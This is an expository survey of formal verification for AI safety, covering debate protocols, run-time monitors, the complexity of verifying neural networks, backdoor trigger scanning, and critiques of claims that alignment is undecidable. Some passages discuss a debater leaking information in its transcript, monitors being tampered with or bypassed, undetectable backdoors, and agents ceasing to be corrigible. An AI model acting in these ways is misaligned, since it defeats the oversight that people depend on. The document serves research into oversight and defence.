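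The section on agents used the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)". In a debate about it, the opponent picks x, the defender picks y, and the judge checks the two clauses. The defender can always win by picking the opposite of x, so the judge learns that the statement is true without trying every x. With a thousand variables, the debate takes a thousand turns instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks.

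*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge can decide a debate by reading only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. For example, one debater can write out every step of the judge's calculation, and the other can point to a step that is wrong. The judge then checks only that step.

The 2018 theorem assumes optimal play, which may take exponential computation. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and co-authors designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially more. The protocols require that the honest debater can write out its whole argument and that the judge is right about any single step.

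If an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can split a claim into subclaims, choose one to argue about, and repeat. This lets a dishonest debater hide an error. Suppose the debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes that neither debater knows. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent can't tell which subclaim is false. If it challenges a true one, it loses.

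*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen and co-authors, changes the opponent's task to assigning a probability to each subclaim, for example 90% to each of the ten ranges. The other debater, the prover, must pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover can't tell the ranges apart either, it has no reliable way to win.

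An honest prover can win this kind of debate only if its argument is *stable*, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 independent steps that must all be right is not stable, because if the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the whole argument gets only 37%. Without stability, an honest prover may fail to establish something true, but an honest estimator can still defeat any false argument.

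These theorems are about how well debaters can play, so applying them to AI systems also requires assuming that training produces debaters who play that well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater can be honest about the question and still pursue a hidden aim, for instance by leaking information in the transcript.

### Explanations instead of proofs

A verifier could also accept explanations weaker than proofs. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states this idea as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never produce the same output from two different inputs.

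A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output ending in n zeros, and the chance that none did would be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 30, this is about 10 to the power of minus 466 million. Some circuits still have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the n zeros at the end of the input into ones.

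The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an explanation π, such that:

- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation.

If the second condition required V to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which is probably false. As it stands, V may accept some circuits without the property if their structure makes the property plausible. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Then only the n bits in the middle matter, and each of their 2ⁿ cases has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so the property holds with a probability of about 37%. V has to accept this structure as an explanation, because some circuits of this kind that have the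 property may have no better explanation.

V would therefore not be a sound verifier. The conjecture limits V's mistakes only on random circuits, so V might be wrong much more often on circuits from training or from an adversary. The conjecture also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanations.

The conjecture appears to still be open. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, researchers from the center wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. One commenter objected that some mathematical facts may have no simpler explanation than that checking confirms them. The researchers replied that the property is too unlikely to be a coincidence. For n = 30, there are fewer than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the size they suggest, so we would not expect even one to have the property by chance. In their experiments, small circuits with the property always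 had an obvious structure that explained it, but this may not hold for large ones.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The rare property is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. This is a surprising coincidence only if a random network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that this holds for wide, deep networks with tanh units, but not with ordinary ReLU units, whose outputs for different inputs become more alike from layer to layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from each ReLU unit's output fixes this. They argue that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure in a network. If it is false, networks that nobody can explain may be common.

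The center now works mainly on using a model's weights to estimate how often it fails, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of training a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably low. This work relies on another conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, which holds that such "mechanistic" estimates can always be at least as good as random sampling. The center has a method that beats sampling on average for one class of wide networks with random weights, but trained networks are harder. The center also has not formally defined "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet precise enough to prove.

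A stronger and more formal conjecture was that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a central version of this conjecture. They checked the counterexample in Lean and consider it only a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle, which it does not refute.

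## Which safety properties can be verified in principle?

How hard a property is to verify depends on the system and on the property itself, including whether a violation shows up after finitely many steps, how the claim combines "for all" with "there is", and whether anyone can state the property precisely. Some properties that no algorithm can verify in advance are still easy to guarantee while the system runs.

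### "Never" and "eventually"

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such runs, and a program has the property if all of its runs are in the set. They distinguish two kinds:

- A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Every run that violates it reaches a point of no return after finitely many steps, and no continuation from there satisfies the property.
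- A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it, so it is never too late.

For the delivery robot, "never falls down the stairs" is a safety property and "eventually reaches the goal" is a liveness property. "Reaches the goal within 100 steps" is a safety property, because a robot that has not arrived after 100 steps has already violated it. These terms are technical, so "after a gas leak, the alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property even though its purpose is safety.

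Every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "finishes with the right answer" combines "never finishes with a wrong answer" (safety) with "eventually finishes" (liveness). To prove this for any property P, let S contain the runs that never reach a point after which P cannot be satisfied, and let L contain the runs that either satisfy P or reach such a point. S is a safety property. L is a liveness property because any finite run either has a continuation that satisfies P or has already reached such a point. The runs in both S and L are exactly those that satisfy P.

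Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. To prove a safety property, we look for an invariant, as in the busy beaver proof. To prove a liveness property, we look for a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of tasks left to do.

For programs in a Turing-complete language, both kinds are undecidable in general, but liveness can be worse. The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts undecidable problems by how often the question switches between "for all" and "there is":

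| Claim about a program | Form | Class | What an algorithm can confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It halts on a given input | there is a time | Σ₁ | that the claim is true |
| It never outputs DELETE | for all inputs and all times | Π₁ | that the claim is false |
| It halts on every input | for every input, there is a time | Π₂ | neither |

Running a program cannot settle whether it halts on every input. Watching it never proves that it will run forever on some input, and there are always more inputs to try. Even a device that could decide the halting problem would not be enough. It could check inputs one by one and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever if any existed, but otherwise the search would never end.

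### Stopping a system in time

A developer who cannot prove that a program will obey a rule can sometimes enforce the rule while the program runs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a system step by step and stop it just before it would break a rule. Firewalls and the memory protection in operating systems work like this.

A monitor can enforce the rule that a program must not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and switches from the first to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program would ever break this rule is as hard as the halting problem, but enforcing the rule requires no prediction. A monitored program can't break the rule, whatever its code looks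 like. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because monitored programs are a restricted class whose members all comply.

Schneider concludes that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it observes only what has happened so far. It cannot ensure that a program finishes its task, for example, since stopping the program does not make it finish.

A monitor that acts by stopping the system cannot enforce some safety properties. "No user waits more than 10 seconds" is one example, because time keeps passing after the system stops. If the limit is instead 10 of the system's own steps, the monitor can enforce it, since a stopped system takes no more steps, but this doesn't help the user who is waiting.

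Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, identify two further obstacles, one of which is that the monitor's response may itself break the rule. For example, a monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce "this program never halts". This matters for physical systems because switching off an aircraft's controller mid-flight would not keep the aircraft safe.

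The other obstacle is that a monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a program signals that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program and can't take it back. If the first program uses the resource again, a monitor will detect it, but two programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program sends the signal, whether that program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

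Every rule that a monitor can enforce belongs to Π₁, the class that includes rules such as "the program never outputs DELETE", but monitors can't enforce every rule in Π₁. A monitor can also enforce any rule that an algorithm can check in advance, because it can run the check when the program starts.

This kind of guarantee also requires the monitor to detect every relevant action. Schneider notes that a system may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it, and that the rule holds only if the monitor recognises them all. The system must also be unable to tamper with the monitor.

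### Rules about several runs at once

Some rules compare what a program does in different runs. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this rule exactly, because observing one run doesn't show what the program would have done without the file. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the program list the folder, but this also stops programs that would list the folder and ignore the file.

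Hamlen and colleagues show that rewriting a program before it runs can enforce a policy that monitoring cannot. A rewriting tool can edit the program so that every listing of the folder leaves out the secret file. This stops the program from reacting to the file and doesn't change its behaviour if it would have ignored the file anyway. The tool never has to determine whether the program would have reacted, a question that is undecidable and not even in Π₁.

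No tool can rewrite every program so that it halts on at least one input without changing the behaviour of programs that already do, because we could use such a tool to decide which programs halt on at least one input.

### How many times the question alternates

Questions about a ReLU network that makes a single pass are decidable, but counting alternations between "for all" and "there is" is still a good guide to their difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) bases a classification on Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem about statements over the real numbers that use only addition, multiplication by constants, comparisons and logical connectives. Questions about a ReLU network's inputs take this form because a network with known weights multiplies its inputs only by constants. Deciding such a statement is in co-NP if it has a single block of "for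 all", and in NP if it has a single block of "there is". Each further switch between the two moves the problem up one level in the *polynomial hierarchy*, whose second level consists of Σ₂ᴾ ("there is … for all") and Π₂ᴾ ("for all … there is").

Several useful properties need only one block, because they say that for all pairs of inputs, the outputs are related in some way:

- *Monotonicity*: raising a given input never lowers the output.
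- *Non-interference*: changing the secret part of the input never changes the output, as in the bank's check that its network ignores gender.
- *Counterfactual fairness*, in the version that Wurm studies: switching a protected attribute, such as gender, never changes the decision.

All three are co-NP-complete, like robustness. They are in co-NP because a pair of inputs that breaks the rule is a short certificate of the violation. Monotonicity is hard because checking it can decide 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a network g whose output lies between 0 and 1, is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches 1 somewhere if it is satisfiable. A new network takes an extra input t between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, g − t). If g is always 0, so is the new output. If g is positive for some input, raising t from 0 lowers the output there. The new network is therefore monotone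 (non-decreasing) in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Existing verifiers can check these properties by comparing two copies of the network, but exact non-interference is often too strict. If the secret is correlated with anything in the training data, a trained network will probably depend on it slightly. A more useful rule might be that for every applicant in one group, there is an applicant in the other whose score is nearly the same. This rule has the form "for all … there is", so the problem of checking it is in Π₂ᴾ. Wurm conjectures that the problem is complete for that class.

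### Searching for a backdoor

An attacker who supplies training data can plant a *backdoor*, which makes the network misbehave only when its input contains a *trigger*. In the standard example, the trigger is a small patch of pixels that makes the network output a particular label, whatever the rest of the image shows. A scanner that knows where the patch would be has to decide whether *there is* a pattern for the patch such that, *for all* images containing it, the network outputs the target label.

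If each pixel has finitely many possible values, this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level above robustness in the polynomial hierarchy. A patch of three by three grey pixels with 256 levels each has about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, and testing even one of them is co-NP-complete. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no scanner that makes only a polynomial number of verifier queries can find every trigger. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard in the same way, except that the search is over positions with fixed values rather than over values at fixed positions.

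Many scanners treat pixel values as continuous, which makes the search easier to run but changes the problem being solved. In the hardness proof, each pixel of the patch represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A value of 1/2 makes both the variable and its negation count as false, so a continuous search can report a trigger even if no permitted pattern is a trigger. Wurm suggests this may be why such scanners sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single constructed formula. It is also unknown whether the continuous problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

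The definition is narrower than the practical problem, since a trigger that works on most images but not all can still be dangerous. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is also planted behaviour that no efficient detector can find.

### When the weights are uncertain

So far the weights have been known constants. But memory faults can change a stored weight, and analog chips, which represent weights as physical quantities, introduce a small error into every weight. A developer may want to know whether any combination of small errors could make the network produce a forbidden output.

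Unknown weights make reachability harder to check because the network now multiplies unknowns by each other, even though the question still has only one block, "there are weights and an input such that …". Suppose the network passes the input 1 through two linear units in a row that both use the same stored weight w, so the output is w². If w should be 1.4 but may be off by 0.1, the output can be exactly 2, but only if w is √2. Because √2 has infinitely many digits, we can't write it out in full as a certificate or find it with a linear program. When the weights are known, a ReLU network that can reach the forbidden region always has an input with a short description that takes it there.

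Problems of this kind make up the class ∃ℝ ("there exist real numbers"). The standard example is deciding whether a list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Tarski's algorithm shows that they are decidable. The class contains NP and lies within PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to be larger than NP.

Wurm proves that checking a network with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete even if every unit is linear. With known weights, a network of linear units is a single linear function, and checking it takes polynomial time. Wurm's proof encodes systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and ab = 1, which are already ∃ℝ-complete to solve. To express ab = 1, the network uses an uncertain weight q twice, once to multiply a and once to output q. The output region requires q = b and qa = 1.

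The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if tighter manufacturing tolerances shrink the permitted errors polynomially as the network grows. For networks with ReLU units, deciding whether every combination of small errors is harmless is complete for the complementary class ∀ℝ.

Once a complete verifier has determined which units are active, it relies on the rest of the problem being linear. When the weights are uncertain, the rest of the problem isn't linear. Interval bounds still work, but they are incomplete.

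The theorem's proof needs weights that the network uses in two places, as convolutional networks do. The complexity is unknown if each weight is used only once or if only one weight is wrong. If each weight can take only values from a finite list, as when bits flip in digital memory, the faulty weights have a short description and the problem is in NP again.

### Properties that nobody can write down

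"This program writes no file outside this folder" is a formal statement because the operating system defines files, folders and writes. "This system harms no one" can't be verified until someone formally specifies how the system's outputs affect the world and which results count as harmful, since nothing in a program or a list of weights defines people or harm.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a *world model* that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

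The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. This applies the idea of sound abstraction to the world instead of a program. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact. A verifier can prove that an abstraction covers everything a network can do, because the network is a mathematical object, but whether a model covers everything that can happen in the world is an empirical question.

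The main objection in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof about software does not cover the physical system the software controls. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The proof did not cover the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

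Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus harms people, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, an advanced simulation modeled a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees that we understand biology far too poorly to do this.

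Even a correct proof about a machine's design would not show that the machine on someone's desk matches that design. Users of an online chatbot have no way of checking which system is answering them.

Ammann (2025) replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without predicting what will happen in detail. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to rule out an infection. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since sound but incomplete methods usually reject some safe cases. But it is doubtful that the test would be sound for harm in general. Dickson mentions DNA that someone inserts into human cells by gene editing, and such DNA doesn't need to get in on its own.

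Steve Omohundro, who worked on the 2024 proposal, gives a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A board of experts could list permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would make nothing else. This replaces "makes nothing harmful" with "makes only what is on the list", which is formal and easy to enforce. People would still have to make the hard judgement about harm, but only once, in advance, and engineers would have to prove only that nobody can bypass the check. Omohundro would use such gatekeepers more widely, requiring an AI system to submit a proof with each proposed action, as in proof-carrying code.

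Ammann also suggests ways to reduce what the verifier has to prove. Before each step, the verifier can show that a simpler backup controller could still take over safely, instead of showing that the advanced controller is safe forever. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup if they differ. This helps where simply stopping the system would be dangerous, but someone still has to prove that the backup is safe, and the monitor has to detect the difference in time.

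The two sides disagree less about which systems the approach suits than about how much those systems matter. Ammann recommends it for power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but concedes that it suits chatbots poorly because natural language is too open-ended. One critic objects in the comments that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI systems to argue that it is needed. Another asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would require.

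AI systems have since become far better at finding and formalising proofs, as their refutation of the ETH shows. This helps with the verifier, as Dickson expected, but does not address Dickson's doubt that AI would soon help as much with models and specifications.

### Eight properties compared

In this table, "program" means any program in a Turing-complete language, and "network" means a ReLU network that makes a single pass. The last column covers a monitor that watches one run at a time and can only block an action or stop the system.

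| Property | Can we state it formally? | Decidable in advance? | Tractable? | Can a monitor enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program writes no file outside one folder | Yes | No | PSPACE-complete if memory is limited | Yes |
| A program eventually answers every request | Yes | No | PSPACE-complete if memory is limited | No |
| A program answers every request within 10 seconds | Yes, if we know how fast the hardware is | No | PSPACE-complete if memory is limited | No, it can't stop time |
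| A network's credit score never falls as income rises | Yes | Yes | co-NP-complete, but some designs guarantee it | No, the rule compares several runs |
| No pattern in a given patch forces a network's label | Yes | Yes | Π₂ᴾ-complete | No, the rule compares several runs |
| Small errors in a network's weights never push its output above a limit | Yes | Yes | ∀ℝ-complete | Yes, by blocking the output |
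| A robot's chance of falling is below 1.5% | Yes, given a model with probabilities | Yes, if its policy has finite memory | Polynomial time if the model lists its states | No, one run doesn't reveal a probability |
| A system harms no one | Only relative to a model of the world | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Only for harms it can recognise and prevent in time |

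## Do proofs that alignment or containment is undecidable succeed?

Several papers argue that undecidability makes it impossible to contain an advanced AI system or to prove that it is aligned (that it does what people intend). Most of their core theorems are correct, because they restate known results about arbitrary programs. Applying them to AI requires a further premise, such as that an advanced system must be able to run every program, and these premises are much less well supported than the theorems. Some of the newer theorems are false as stated.

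### A machine that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues gave the best-known argument in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. It runs as follows:

1. To contain a system, we need an algorithm that takes the system's program and input, and lets the program run exactly when this will harm nobody.
2. No algorithm can do this for every program and every input.
3. A superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, must be able to run every program on every input.
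4. Therefore, no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

Step 2 is correct. It follows from the halting problem through a program called HaltHarm, which runs a given Turing machine and then executes an instruction that harms humans.

Step 1 requires predicting harm, which containment does not need. A run-time monitor could instead block the harmful instruction when HaltHarm reaches it. The monitor would have to recognise the harm, but the harm in the proof is a single explicit instruction.

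The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected to step 3 in 2021. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but designers choose which program to build, and they could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This is a good objection, but choosing the program is not quite enough. HaltHarm is a single program, yet its input can contain any other program, so no algorithm can decide for all its inputs whether it will do harm.

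Whether a system will cause harm is undecidable only if a harmful action can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation. The ability to run any program is not enough. Suppose a computer runs whatever program it receives, and its only output is a lamp that turns on when the program halts. No algorithm can predict in every case whether the lamp will turn on, but we know the computer will never launch a missile, because nothing connects it to one.

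Alfonseca and colleagues address the objection that designers could restrict the program to a class that can be verified. They argue that such classes suit tasks like train scheduling but are too weak for a superintelligence. They expect programmers to write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language and give it powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. They think it would need these to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

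But a program written in a Turing-complete language can't necessarily run every other program. For example, a one-line program that prints a sentence can't. Languages in which every program halts can also express almost any practical computation, as long as the programmer knows a time limit. The paper gives no reason why fighting an epidemic would require computations without a known time limit.

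This answer is stronger for AI agents that write and run their own code, because no developer can examine all of that code in advance. A developer can still run the code with a time limit and a short list of permitted actions, but someone must then judge whether those actions are harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that we might not notice when a superintelligence arrives, because no algorithm can decide which programs display superintelligence. By the same reasoning, nobody could recognise a good chess program, but people can do so by playing a few games against it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. CSER's reply to the earlier paper applies here too. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program,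 but we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle because of that.

### Systems that halt and have a judge

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and conclude that developers should build alignment into a model's design. The journal version (2025) states the claim more strongly in its title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

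The paper states that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the system has finitely many possible inputs, as in the paper's example of a network that reads a fixed number of bits. If inputs can be any length, questions about how a program behaves on all inputs can remain undecidable even for programs that always halt, because a program can use its input as a time limit for simulating another program.

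The paper's other proposal, which needs no limit on the input, assumes a *judge function* that takes an input and an output and returns "aligned" or "not aligned". If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a prepared output that the judge accepts. The combined system is aligned on every input, provided the model and the judge always halt.

This is correct, but only by definition, because "aligned" means only that the judge approves. The hard part is left to the judge, which has to recognise harmful outputs. For a proposed drug, that would mean predicting its effects on patients. There must also be an acceptable output for every input. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a car at high speed may have no default action that is always safe.

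A judge that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that comes from several outputs combined. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research in which individually safe answers together revealed harmful information. It also cites a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and co-authors, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

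Melo and colleagues point out that a model that always halts may become part of an agent that loops forever. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The judge can then assess the whole run, but too late to prevent any actions the agent took in the world during it.

### When an attacker chooses the program

The reply that designers choose their own programs does not help if someone else can change those programs. Nayebi (2025) considers this case in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

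Nayebi first describes an agent that is provably corrigible if it maximises its objective exactly. The objective has five parts: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The parts are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for failure in any of the others.

If the agent only approximates the objective, the proof bounds the probability of a violation by the size of the error times a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 20 steps, each counting for 30% as much as the one before, one component of the factor is already about 12 billion, so the bound is useful only if the error is tiny.

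Nayebi proves, by a reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible. Considering arbitrary agents is justified here because an attacker could replace the agent with any program. But the developer doesn't have to answer the question for every program. A simple check can compare the agent's code with an approved copy and reject any change, including harmless ones.

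A corollary extends the result to agents that can consult an oversight method such as debate. It places the set of agents that ever misbehave in a Π class of the arithmetical hierarchy, but the proof describes the agents that never misbehave, a mismatch that does not affect the undecidability.

Nayebi also claims that the problem becomes easy over a limited number of steps, because a randomised algorithm can decide it in polynomial time. An agent counts as safe if its probability of misbehaving within that limit is exactly 0. However, the algorithm runs the agent repeatedly and answers "safe" if the estimated probability is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would normally pass.

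More runs would not fix this. Suppose an agent picks a random assignment for a 3-SAT formula and misbehaves if the assignment satisfies it. Its probability of misbehaving is 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the claimed algorithm would imply that NP is contained in BPP, which most researchers believe is false.

### Verifiers that see only test results

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that two independent barriers prevent any verifier from being sound, complete and fast. The "semantic" barrier combines Rice's theorem with the NP-hardness of checking ReLU networks. Agarwal acknowledges that only the NP-hardness applies to language models with a fixed context window and finite precision.

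The "statistical" barrier is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and a safe and an unsafe system may agree on every input tested. In the paper's example, a model outputs 1 if its input is above a number θ, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so tests on other inputs cannot distinguish them.

But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The paper's definition gives the verifier the whole system, but the proof assumes that it sees only the outputs it requests. The theorem therefore limits testing rather than verification. The two barriers are not independent for a verifier that reads the weights, because P = NP would let it check any ReLU network exactly in polynomial time.

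Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 on a square region. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but failed for squares covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the impossibility. However, 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so a complete verifier could settle the question by solving at most 529 small linear programs.

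Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a similar assumption. One theorem states that every verifier that examines a system's behavior on only finitely many inputs can be fooled by a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes must work this way, because no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. But the proof about the sensor network in the first section covers infinitely many inputs with two cases.

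The paper also argues that AI systems cannot solve the problem by supervising each other. A system can fool a weaker supervisor, and an equally powerful supervisor needs a supervisor of its own, so the chain never ends. Proof-carrying code is a counterexample, because a small, fixed proof checker can verify the work of a far more powerful system, and people can examine the checker. The chain can end with the checker for any claim that someone can state formally and prove.

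### Finite hardware

Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite, halting systems is enough. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. Sentences of first-order logic can use "and", "or", "not", "for all objects" and "there is an object". A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as points joined by arrows.

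The proof translates a Turing machine into a sentence that describes a complete run. The objects stand for moments and tape cells, and the relations record the symbols, the machine's state and its head position. The sentence requires the run to start correctly, follow the machine's table and reach a halting state. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence exactly when the machine halts. The machine therefore runs forever exactly when the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure.

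If a sentence is false in some finite structure, a search through larger and larger finite structures will eventually find one where it is false. But truth in every finite structure is not even semi-decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them, but concedes that checking one fixed structure is decidable, though possibly intractable. Gumbau Mezquita also infers from P ≠ PSPACE that some of these checks take exponential time, but the assumption implies only that they take more than polynomial time.

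A developer who needs a guarantee for one machine, or for all machines up to some size, is not affected by Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Even a claim about structures of every size can have a short proof. Consider this sentence about points and arrows: every point has an arrow leading out, no point has two arrows leading in, and some point has none leading in. With n points, at least n arrows lead out but at most n − 1 lead in, so the sentence is false in every finite structure. (It is true of the infinite set 0, 1, 2 and so on, with an arrow from each number to the next.)

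### Systems that rewrite themselves

A certificate for one version of a program does not automatically apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule that turns every program into its next version, and makes three assumptions:

- The next version's behaviour depends only on the function that the current version computes.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
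- A program that never answers anything is unsafe and stays unsafe.

Under the proof's assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof is correct and applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe or staying unsafe. But its first assumption, that programs with the same behaviour change in the same way, is restrictive. Real self-modification edits code, so two programs with the same behaviour may change in different ways.

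The paper draws two further conclusions that do not follow. One is that no algorithm can determine whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change removes every answer except the one for the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct for all of them.

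The other conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for systems that stop changing what they compute, has a counterexample. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers with a whole number other than 7, and each new version adds 1 to the previous version's answers. This rule meets all three assumptions, since a program that always answers 6 becomes unsafe in its next version. But if the first version always answers 8, the next always answers 9, then 10, and so on. This program never stops changing, and we can easily prove that it will never answer 7.

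A developer could build on this by letting a system change itself only if it supplies a proof that the new version is safe, as in proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita notes that such a system must forgo safe changes whose proofs are too long.

### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) starts from an informal paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but teaching a system to be safe would take examples that cover every rule, and that requires the list. The argument does show that examples alone guarantee nothing. But learning does not require complete coverage, since neural networks recognise handwriting without it. The paper then gives five groups of theorems to support the paradox.

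Checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is co-NP-complete, which is a standard result. Yao extends it to checks with an error tolerance below 1/2ⁿ, the smallest nonzero error rate possible with n on-off inputs.

The paper claims that a tolerance of one error in a billion falls within this hard range for any sufficiently complex system. The reverse is true, because 1/2ⁿ shrinks as systems get more complex. It is already below one in a billion at 30 inputs, so the theorem does not cover this tolerance for systems with 30 or more inputs. About 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a billion on inputs from the tested distribution.

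According to another theorem, safe ReLU networks have *measure zero*, which means that randomly chosen weights have no chance of producing one. This is false. Take a network that outputs ReLU(wx + c) for x between 0 and 1, and call it safe if the output stays below 1. Every choice of w and c between 0 and 0.4 is safe, since the output is at most 0.8. These choices form a square of area 0.16, so the safe networks have positive measure.

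The proof sketch relies on small changes to the weights that make a safe network unsafe, but such changes exist only close to the boundary between safe and unsafe networks. The paper's experiment also contradicts the theorem's conclusion that random sampling cannot find safe policies. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the experiment's safety threshold.

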